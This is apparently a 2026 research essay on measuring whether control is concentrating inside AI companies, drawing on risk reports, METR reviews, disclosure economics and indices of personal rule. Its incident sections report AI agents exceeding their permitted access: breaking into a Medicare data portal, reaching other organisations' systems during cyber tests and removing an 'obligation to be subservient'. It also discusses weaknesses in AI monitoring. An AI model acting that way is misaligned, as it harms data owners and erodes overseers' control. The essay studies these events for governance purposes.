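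The proposed comprehension audits would test understanding directly. Independent auditors inside the company would select a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The contributors would need to understand its design and behavior deeply and have a good grasp of the results, but they would not have to explain everything that happens inside a neural network. If they failed, they would have to pause development of the contribution, and of any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release its work.

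Such a rule would make it harder to replace researchers with agents, because somebody would still have to understand the result. However, Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to catch work that nobody understands, not work that only a few people understand. Contributors pass as a group, as long as some responsible person can explain each key aspect. A company could therefore pass every audit with one research director who understood everything and a staff who understood very little.

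The audits would be much more useful for tracking control if the auditors also recorded how many people could explain each essential part of a training run, and published the smallest of those numbers. If that number fell from twelve to two in a year when research headcount doubled, outsiders would learn that the company had become far more dependent on a few people.

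## What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed and withheld

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, so outsiders depend mainly on what the companies choose to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published an unusual amount about their internal failures. Most of it was about how AI agents behaved, with very little about the people who direct them. These disclosures are still useful for tracking control, because they give a rough idea of how long bad news takes to become public and what even a fairly open company withholds.

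### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. It considered three ways the models might cause a catastrophe: by acting on goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), by automating research, and by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted three admissions by Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It revealed a model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, its contractors' conversations with its models ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

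Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low had eight parts. The first was that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others were that severe unknown misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. The eighth, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" was low, is the closest to concentration of control inside the company, since it would presumably cover a model that someone there had secretly made loyal to themselves. Anthropic gave this part about a page at most, compared with nine pages for hidden abilities.

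In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

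Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities can go out of date within months if capabilities grow at the pace METR has measured.

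The withheld examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for control because the same monitoring would have to catch an employee or executive who misused a model. Suppose a forecaster put the probability that control is concentrating at 20%, then gave Anthropic's public account of its monitoring a likelihood ratio of 0.7. The estimate would fall to 15%. After learning of METR's opinion, the forecaster might raise the ratio to 0.9, which would put the estimate at 18%.

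METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such evidence accumulates only for models that the public can use, so for a model like Model 2, outsiders would have to rely on the company or on evaluators inside it.

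### Why better access led to more redactions

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they would get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

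The number of redactions is a poor guide to how secretive a company is. An evaluator who learns more secrets will usually have more to redact, so counting redactions would penalise the company that gave the most access. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October misalignment review, whose reviewers had seen only its internal report. About two weeks later, it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of AI research automation, for which METR had seen far more. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered METR's earlier pilot study of the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the information redacted from it was generally unimportant to its conclusions.

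METR may now disclose whether the missing evidence would have changed its mind, which is more useful to know, but readers still have to trust its judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was demanding or friendly. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend more of their time producing new evidence. Readers trying to judge whether control is concentrating inside a company would learn more from a list of who can use its strongest model without monitoring than from a finding that its access controls are adequate.

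### How late the news arrived

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases of its agents misbehaving. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first under a new disclosure framework. In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

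OpenAI disclosed four more incidents a month later, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then the total had reached 19, mostly from May or June. An incident from those months that first became public on 16 October would have been 108 to 168 days old.

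In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's delay was longer. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor's configuration error had connected the model to the real internet, although it had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident on 9 September, which had happened in January and which staff had found in August.

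These delays include both the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to publish it. Anthropic took six to eight months to discover the January incident, which shows that nobody had looked in the right place, but published it within six weeks of finding it. If the company had discovered the incident in February and published it in September, the total delay would have been about the same, but somebody would have decided to keep quiet. Outsiders need the date of discovery, as well as the dates of the incident and the announcement, to tell these cases apart.

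Anthropic's search also shows that a company can overlook relevant records of its own. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some from runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, whose request thus led indirectly to the discovery. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about.

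The agents in these cases left records, and most of the staff had no personal reason to destroy them. An executive who misused a model might have the motive and the authority to avoid leaving records. The delays for agent incidents are therefore probably closer to a minimum than an average for the kind of abuse Forethought describes.

### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares it with New York's similar RAISE Act and with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The rules in all three jurisdictions deal with models used only inside a company, but the public learns very little about those models under them.

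| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal models | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | The same | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Detailed reports | Public reports when a model goes to third parties | The same | Reports to regulators when a model goes on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
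| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Separate rules for serious incidents |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that finds one seven months late can still report it on time. The duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which may not include a minor data breach. The reports go to California officials, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

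SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. These provisions do not clearly cover an infrastructure engineer who notices that the chief executive is using a model without logs, though that engineer might know more about internal concentration of control than anyone on the safety team. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

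*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three ways in which internal models can escape scrutiny. One is unclear scope. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company that restricted a model to ten senior people might argue that its use was no longer extensive and that it therefore had fewer obligations.

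Companies also change internal models continuously. A model assessed in January could receive new training and tools every day in February, and the company decides when these changes together require disclosure. Under the EU rules, too, the developer judges whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case.

Finally, regulators cannot check what they receive. Companies send only summaries of their test results to California, and nobody independently verifies those summaries. When a model is released, users, researchers and journalists might notice a problem that the company left out, but only people inside the company can notice one in an internal model.

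A company must still write a framework, but it has considerable freedom over what the framework contains. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both documents as giving the company necessary flexibility. Whoever is right, none of the duties described above would reveal that the number of people with access to a model had fallen from a thousand to ten.

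### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors might find such a change if companies let them look. In September 2026 several developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes one of the accord's commitments as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

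The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Outsiders can easily check whether each company has met this first deadline, but hiring an auditor costs a large company very little. Leaders who were concentrating control would probably hire one too, if they could choose a lenient firm or limit what it saw. If companies with such leaders have a 90% chance of meeting the deadline and other companies have a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.95. Someone who put the chance that a company's leaders were concentrating control at 20% should then lower it only to 19% when the company meets the deadline.

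The January standards could matter more. "Internal controls" might include rules on who can approve unmonitored access, whether executives can change their own permissions, and how long the company keeps its logs. An auditor could test specific rules like these. METR already works inside Anthropic, which also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. It will be worth finding out whether the auditor at each company that signed reports to the chief executive or directly to the board, and whether it can publish without permission.

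### What companies have stopped publishing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI developers disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering subjects such as training data, compute, testing and the use of their main models. Companies could supply information, and the researchers decided whether it met each indicator.

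| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average score across all companies fell from 58 to about 40, which may be partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and scored a different set of companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a high score was possible. However, IBM has less to lose by describing its models because it is not competing to build the most capable ones.

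In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the compute used to train it. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld both, along with details of the hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Meta published a long technical paper on its Llama 3 models in 2024 but no comparable paper for Llama 4 the following year.

Most of these omissions are weak evidence about internal concentration. Competitors could use details of training data or model size, so even a company run by a committee of hundreds would have reason to hide them. The index is a better measure of how companies respond to competition than of who controls them, and a company's total out of 100 could fall by ten points without any change in what outsiders know about access or decision-making.

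### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what buyers should infer when a seller keeps quiet. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that nearly every seller will reveal what it knows if it can prove its claims, disclosure is free, and buyers know that it has the information.

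Suppose five AI companies give 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of their technical staff access to their strongest model, and each wants outsiders to think its figure is high. If all five are silent, outsiders assume the average, 50%, so the companies at 90% and 70% gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30%, so the company at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the company at 30% also publishes. Only the company at 10% stays silent, and outsiders can infer that its figure is the lowest.

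This result fails if disclosure harms the company that discloses, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing harms each company as much as a 25-point fall in its reputation for wide access. The company at 90% still publishes. That lowers the average of the others to 40%, so the company at 70% publishes too, because 70 − 25 is 45. The average of the last three is 30%, so the company at 50% stays silent, because 50 − 25 is only 25. The silent companies now include one that gives half its staff access as well as one that gives access to a tenth.

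Disclosure does have drawbacks for AI companies. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that information about compute and training is commercially sensitive. These are fairly convincing reasons to withhold the details of a training method, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of people who can use a model, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from that number about how to build one.

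The result also fails if the company might not have the information, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders then cannot tell a company that is hiding bad news from one that never looked. Anthropic could not have disclosed its January incident in February because it did not know about the incident then. No company can publish how many people understand a training run unless it has tested them.

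Both conditions fit into one likelihood ratio. Let h be the chance that a company with good news has the information, and d the chance that it would publish the information if it had it. If companies with bad news never publish, then

likelihood ratio of silence = 1 ÷ (1 − h × d)

The probabilities in the table are invented. "Bad news" means control is concentrating, and the last column shows how a 20% estimate changes.

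| What the company is silent about | h | d | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many staff can use the strongest model, when hardly any company publishes this | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| The same figure, when half of companies with good news publish it | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| How it divides compute between teams | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 21% |
| How many people could explain a training run | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 22% |
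| A figure that it published last year | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 38% |

The first two rows show that a company's silence can be more informative when another company discloses. No AI developer is known to publish regular figures on access to its strongest model, so one company's silence now means very little. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to publish them and OpenAI did not, OpenAI's silence would become real evidence. Journalists and investors could encourage disclosure by asking every company the same precise question.

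The last row shows why a sudden fall in disclosure is usually more informative than a low level. A company that has never published a figure may not have it or may consider it too sensitive, but if it published the figure last year, neither reason explains the omission unless something has changed. For example, Anthropic gave the date on which wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. If it stopped giving such dates for later models, competition would be a weak excuse. The ratio of 2.5 is still probably too high for a single omission, because companies that are concentrating control might keep publishing the figure, and report formats change for ordinary reasons.

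Former employees' silence follows the same formula. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements lowered d for everyone who signed them.

### The penalty for being candid

Companies that disclose a lot can look worse than companies that disclose little. Suppose company A has ten serious incidents in a year, finds eight and publishes all eight, while company B has forty, finds eight and publishes two. A newspaper that counted published incidents would conclude that A was four times as dangerous as B, although B had four times as many incidents.

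Anthropic has already faced something like this penalty. Calvin's list of reasons to distrust the company included its published estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI development. Amodei replied that such things were ordinary business and that Anthropic had made many costly decisions in favour of safety, including strong biological safeguards. The August report also gave critics the contractor conversations and an instance, noted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

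The objection is a good reason to consider how hard each company looked for problems rather than rank companies by the number they admit. Four incidents after a scan of 481 million transcripts are fairly reassuring about the period and systems scanned, but they would not be if customers had reported them and the company had not searched its own records. If outsiders punish every admission regardless of the search behind it, companies will publish less, which lowers d and makes every company's silence harder to interpret.

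A developer can be candid about one subject and not about others. Anthropic published embarrassing facts in August, but the examples it left out still lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring. It may have withheld them for security reasons, since describing how monitoring fails would help anyone trying to evade it. Still, they were worse news than what it published, as Grossman and Milgrom would have predicted. The 19 incidents OpenAI disclosed also reveal little about who controls the company. A small group of leaders could willingly describe its agents' mistakes in detail while saying nothing about its own access to those agents.

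### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from insiders

A company can hide something from the public while telling its board, its auditors and most of its staff. Anthropic did roughly this with the examples in its internal risk report, at least as far as METR was concerned. Companies keep many such secrets, so this kind of secrecy is very weak evidence of concentrating control. If 90% of companies where control is concentrating would withhold a particular set of safety details from the public, and 85% of other companies would too, then withholding them is only about 1.06 times as likely where control is concentrating.

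Secrecy from people inside the company is much more serious, because they cannot object to a decision they do not know about. The minimal winning coalition for that decision shrinks to those who do know. Helen Toner, for example, has said that OpenAI's board was not told in advance about the release of ChatGPT. If 30% of companies where control is concentrating would hide an important model or release from their board, and only 5% of others would, the likelihood ratio is 6. Learning that a company had done this would then raise a 20% estimate that control is concentrating there to 60%. But the public heard Toner's account only eighteen months after the release.

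When Anthropic stopped METR's check of how it divides compute, it withheld a figure that its finance staff and research leaders must already have known. Withholding it from an outside evaluator is a little more worrying than leaving it out of a public report, because METR could have confirmed the figure without publishing it. It would be more worrying still if Anthropic's directors had asked for the figure and management had refused.

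A developer can also inform its directors but not its staff, or the reverse. Management might brief the board fully on an unreleased model while telling most employees nothing, which would preserve the directors' formal check but remove the employees' informal one. Or thousands of employees might use a model every day without the directors ever hearing about its risks. A useful disclosure would therefore state which of these groups received the full risk report, when, and whether anyone had removed material first. This would reveal no technical secrets, and an auditor could verify it from the distribution list.

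## Comparing the cases and combining indicators into a forecast

A distribution list for a risk report would be evidence about who controls a company, and a forecaster has to weigh it with all the rest. The table lists the main observation from each of the six cases. A likelihood ratio near 1, between about 0.8 and 1.25, changes a 20% estimate by less than four percentage points. A modest ratio, up to 3, raises it to at most 43%, and any ratio above 3 counts as strong.

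| Case | What moved | Before or after control changed | Best innocent explanation | Rough likelihood ratio and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis | Altman outlasted three of the four directors who dismissed him | After: the board already depended on staff and Microsoft | The directors barely explained themselves, and employees had shares to sell | Modest, about 1.5: a chief executive who is gathering control is likelier to survive a dismissal, but hundreds of employees decided this one |
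| Anthropic's share structure | Four founders will decide most stockholder votes | Before: the press reported the plan two months ahead of the filing | Protection from investors who want profit first | Modest, at most about 2.1, for anything hidden, because such shares are common; the legal change needs no ratio |
| Departures from OpenAI's safety teams | Superalignment lost its leaders and closed without the compute it expected | After: management had been refusing requests for months | Scarce chips and better offers elsewhere | Modest, 2 to 3: the refusals show who decided |
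| Internal and released models | The public waited 105 days for a model of Mythos's class | Before, if control narrows at all | Fear of cyberattacks | Near 1, about 1.2: a careful company would also wait |
| Staff and compute | AI took over much of the research while Anthropic kept hiring | Before: replacing researchers would come later | Competition to build better models | Near 1: headcount rises in either case |
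| Company disclosures | Companies described their agents' failures but not who has access to what | After, often by months | Trade secrets and security | Near 1 for silence towards the public; strong, about 6, for hiding a model from the board |

All these ratios are judgments, because few of the cases have a known outcome. A reasonable person could put 3 where the table has 1.5.

The rows also concern different companies, so multiplying the whole column would be a mistake. Anthropic's share structure, for example, is not evidence about who controls OpenAI.

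### Counting one cause twice

A forecaster who starts with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by four, to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Now suppose that both indicators come from one reorganisation, in which management closes a safety team and the team's leader resigns. The reorganisation is twice as likely at a company where control is concentrating, but once it happens, the closure and the resignation follow equally often at any company. Seeing both is then still only twice as likely under concentration, and the estimate stays near 33%. In general, for indicators A and B,

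combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B among companies where A has already happened

The last term is 2 if the indicators are independent and 1 if the reorganisation fully explains the resignation. Real cases usually fall in between. If, given the team's closure, the resignation were 1.3 times as likely with concentration as without it, the combined ratio would be 2.6 and the estimate would be 39%.

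Many of the indicators in the six cases have causes in common:

- The crisis of November 2023 took Sutskever away from work. By several accounts this worsened Superalignment's shortage of compute, and the departures and the closure followed.
- OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 moved safety under research and probably explains some of the exits that summer, as well as the splitting up of Preparedness.
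- Anthropic's plan to list its shares produced both the founders' special class and the filing that disclosed it.
- The jump in the ability of Anthropic's models led it to hold Mythos back and to restrict some computing clusters. It also sped up research, which gave the company more to redact from METR's assessment.

If we start with a 20% chance that running OpenAI now requires fewer people's agreement than it did in mid-2023, treating the crisis and Superalignment as independent evidence, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 2.5, would raise it to 48%. One probably led to the other, so a combined ratio between 2 and 3 is more defensible. The lower end looks better because OpenAI later said that its promise of 20% of its compute covered safety work across the company rather than one team's.

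The reorganisation of July 2026 might contribute a ratio between 1 and 2. Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had delayed models counts the other way, with a ratio between 0.5 and 1. Using ratios of 2, 1.5 and 0.75 for the three pieces of evidence gives a combined ratio of 2.25 and an estimate of 36%. The least worrying value in each range gives 20%, and the most worrying gives 60%. These estimates all assume that the three pieces of evidence are independent, which is generous because OpenAI set up the committee in the month that Superalignment closed.

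### How political scientists measure personal rule

Researchers who study dictatorships have a similar problem. They want to know how far power has passed from a ruling party or an army to one person, and the people involved have good reason to hide it. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz use data they collected on about 200 dictatorial regimes since the Second World War. Their index of personal rule has eight items, which coders judge for every year of a leader's rule. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, describes the items in detail. The table pairs them with rough equivalents at an AI developer.

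| What the index codes | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | Can outsiders see the equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to office depends on loyalty to the leader | Senior posts go to the chief executive's close associates | Partly |
| The leader creates a new support party after taking power | Leaders create a new body to hold votes, such as Anthropic's Founder LLC | Yes |
| The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee | The chief executive chooses the directors | Only the formal rules |
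| That committee is absent or approves whatever the leader decides | The board never refuses the chief executive | Rarely |
| The leader personally controls the security apparatus | The chief executive controls access to models and the logs of their use | No |
| The leader promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire | The chief executive replaces the people who run the largest training runs | Partly |
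| The leader creates a paramilitary unit, guard or new security force | A new research team with its own compute answers only to the chief executive | Sometimes |
| The leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | The chief executive dismisses senior critics | The dismissals, but seldom the reasons |

A statistical method called item response theory turns the answers into one score. It comes from educational testing, where a hard question that only strong students answer correctly reveals more about them than one that nearly everyone gets right. In the two-parameter version, for an item with a yes-or-no answer,

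chance of a yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the leader's personal power, b is the level of power at which yes and no are equally likely, and a is how sharply the item separates strong leaders from weak ones. Suppose b is 1 and two leaders have θ of 0 and 2. If a is 2, the chances of a yes are 12% and 88%, so a yes is 7.4 times as likely from the stronger leader. If a is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, and the ratio is only 1.6. So a, much like a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a yes indicates a more powerful leader.

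The model estimates a, b and θ together from the pattern of answers, and the index then runs from 0 to 1. An item that tends to appear along with the others gets a high a, and one that appears at random gets a low one. Nobody has to know beforehand which leaders were dominant, which makes the method attractive for studying AI developers, whose true state is also unknown. But the standard model assumes that the items are independent once the leader's power is known. If one reorganisation regularly produced two of the items, the model would count their joint appearance as evidence of personal power, which is the same double counting.

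Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, compared the index with older classifications of regimes and found that it added information about change over time and was distinct from how democratic or autocratic a country was. Wright then used it to study which regimes start conflicts and which collapse. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite case comparisons in which it tracked the steady rise of individual dictators better than a rival measure did.

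Other evidence suggests that personal rule is hard to measure consistently. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures of it and found correlations between pairs of only 0.12 to 0.46, while measures of autocracy itself correlated at 0.73 to 0.92. Even the three designed for dictatorships correlated with one another at no more than 0.43. The measures broadly agreed about Pinochet's Chile but disagreed about Mao's China. The choice of measure also changed the results. By one measure, personal rule was associated with about 1% lower national income in the first year, compared with other autocracies. By the index of Geddes and colleagues, there was no detectable difference. Specialists disagree this much about Mao even with decades of archives, so two careful observers of OpenAI could easily reach different scores.

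### What carries over to companies

The order in which dictators act is suggestive. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that of the 209 leaders who began with a single move to control civilian institutions, 166 started with loyal appointments, usually in their first year. Only seven leaders began with a military purge alone. They lasted 3.7 years on average, while the 29 who purged as a second step lasted 16 years. This is partly because a leader has to survive for some time to take a second step.

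This is a reason to pay more attention to who fills senior posts at AI developers, since dramatic dismissals may come late. But almost every new chief executive appoints trusted people, so a single appointment would have a ratio near 1. A series of appointments, like the replacement of xAI's founding team, would be stronger evidence.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also describe research on failed coups. After a failed coup, the ruler learns of a threat from inside, which is a motive to gather power, and further threats are less credible for a while, which is an opportunity to do so. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was lawful and was not a coup, but its failure could have given him the same motive and opportunity. On this view, the crisis was also a leading indicator that he might gather more power.

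The coding method carries over well. A research group could fix rules for each item, have several people apply them independently to every company every year, and publish where they disagree. The group should not rely on charters alone. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda criticise early measures that used formal limits on the executive, which hardly vary, or the leader's time in office, which is partly a result of having consolidated power. In *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) have already applied the approach in a setting closer to a company. They measured how much control leaders have over their parties relative to other senior members. Like companies, these parties operate under the law and their members can leave.

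The statistical method used for dictators does not carry over to AI companies because there is too little data. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda had 466 dictators to study, whereas perhaps ten companies develop leading AI models, and most have done so for only a few years. A model with eight items has 16 item parameters to estimate, plus a score for each company in each year. Most answers would stay the same from year to year, and some would be missing for every company. Analysts could estimate the items about votes and boards from hundreds of other founder-led technology firms, but not the item about exclusive access to an unreleased model, because those firms have no close equivalent. For now, the makers of a company index would have to choose the weights themselves, and they should show how the ranking changes under other weights.

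### Safety scorecards

The best-known scorecard for AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses weights of roughly this kind. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

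Only four indicators belong to that area, and three of them concern whistleblowing. The fourth measures whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. It doesn't measure how many people share control, so a company with one unchecked founder could score well if its charter bound it tightly to a mission. Two indicators in other areas are also relevant. One covers who is responsible for risk and whether oversight is independent, and the other covers how the company monitors and controls models that it uses internally.

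The written findings are more useful than the grades. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Both concern who has a veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evidently has none, though the board's safety committee does.

The index has to assume that official reports are truthful, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, including xAI, which had answered in the previous editions. A company that stops answering usually reveals more than one that never answered, but xAI had merged with SpaceX a few months earlier, and the person who filled in the form may have left. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's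 summer reorganisation and Anthropic's filing, so the current grades do not reflect either.

### Questions that forecasters are already answering

Forecasting sites have a few related questions. One, on Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, is whether a leading AI lab will have no internal safety team. In September 2025 forecasters gave a 64% chance of this in 2026. By June Metaculus had resolved the 2026 part as yes, and the estimate for 2030 was 28%. The question is easy to understand, but it does not distinguish teams that can block a release from teams that only advise.

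Other questions concern conflict at the top. On the prediction site Manifold, *Will Anthropic have a major conflict involving its unique corporate structure similar* to OpenAI's before 2030 stood at 39% in April 2026. The removal of Amodei by the board would count. Two markets on whether Altman would cease to be OpenAI's chief executive by the end of 2026 nearly agreed in June, at 14.5% on Accrue and 16% in Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*

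It is hard to tell whether any of these answers would be evidence for or against concentration. A chief executive's departure might be evidence against it if the board forced the departure, since that would show the board's power was real, but not if the chief executive resigned under pressure from one dominant investor. A low chance of departure may mean that nobody can remove the chief executive, or that nobody wants to.

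Past forecasts of this kind also give reason for caution. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that the nonprofit's board would lose control of OpenAI's business before 2026. Five months later, two attorneys general had persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. During the 2023 crisis, CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported that the market's estimate of the probability that Altman would return had risen from 10% to 55% in a day. Although traders could read the board's bylaws, they could not tell how much power the staff had until the staff used it.

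### Six questions with public answers

Forecasters would do better to ask about specific powers, name the document that settles each question, and decide in advance which answer suggests concentration.

| Question | Date | Source | Answer that suggests concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI have weakened its foundation's power over the company's directors, or the safety committee's power to halt releases? | 31 December 2027 | OpenAI's prospectus and the two attorneys general's websites | Yes, if management gains the power |
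| Will at least two voting directors of the OpenAI Foundation have no vote on the company's board? | 30 June 2027 | OpenAI's published lists of directors | No |
| Will the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors hold a majority of Anthropic's filled board seats? | 30 June 2027 | Anthropic's latest securities filing | No |
| Will Founder LLC have five or fewer members? | 31 December 2027 | Anthropic's securities filings | Yes |
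| Will the system card for Anthropic's first new frontier model of 2027 give the date when wide internal use began? | 31 December 2027 | The system card | No |
| Will Google have named a body that can halt a deployment without executives' agreement? | 31 December 2027 | Google DeepMind's published safety framework | No |

The OpenAI question about weakened powers is still open. In June, Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure hindered a listing. The question needs the condition about management because ordinary stockholders might gain the power instead, which would widen the group that chooses directors.

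The threshold for Founder LLC is five members because a majority of six is still four people, and the number needed falls to three only when a second founder leaves. The question about the trust relies on a securities filing because Anthropic's earlier announcements were ambiguous.

The answers about voting power would be direct evidence of a change in legal authority. For the system card question, the forecaster needs a likelihood ratio. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of leaving out the date if control is concentrating and a 25% chance if it is not. The ratio is 1.6, so an omission would raise a 20% estimate to 29%, and a published date would lower it to 17%. The overall probability of an omission is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 28%. Weighting the two possible estimates by their probabilities gives the original 20%. A question is worth asking if the two answers would lead to clearly different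 estimates and neither answer is almost certain in advance.

Some of these answers could share a cause. OpenAI's listing could change the foundation's powers and membership, and a dispute among Anthropic's leaders could empty seats on the board and in the LLC at once. If both Anthropic questions came out badly in the same month, a forecaster should check whether a single dispute caused both before counting them as two separate warnings.

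### How companies could game an indicator

Publishing an indicator gives companies a reason to manipulate it. Suppose an event occurs at 60% of companies where control is concentrating and at 30% of others, a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of the concentrating companies that would have shown the event learn to avoid it, the event occurs at 30% of both groups and no longer helps distinguish them. If even more avoid it, the event becomes evidence that control is not concentrating, and a forecaster who still uses the old ratio will adjust the forecast in the wrong direction.

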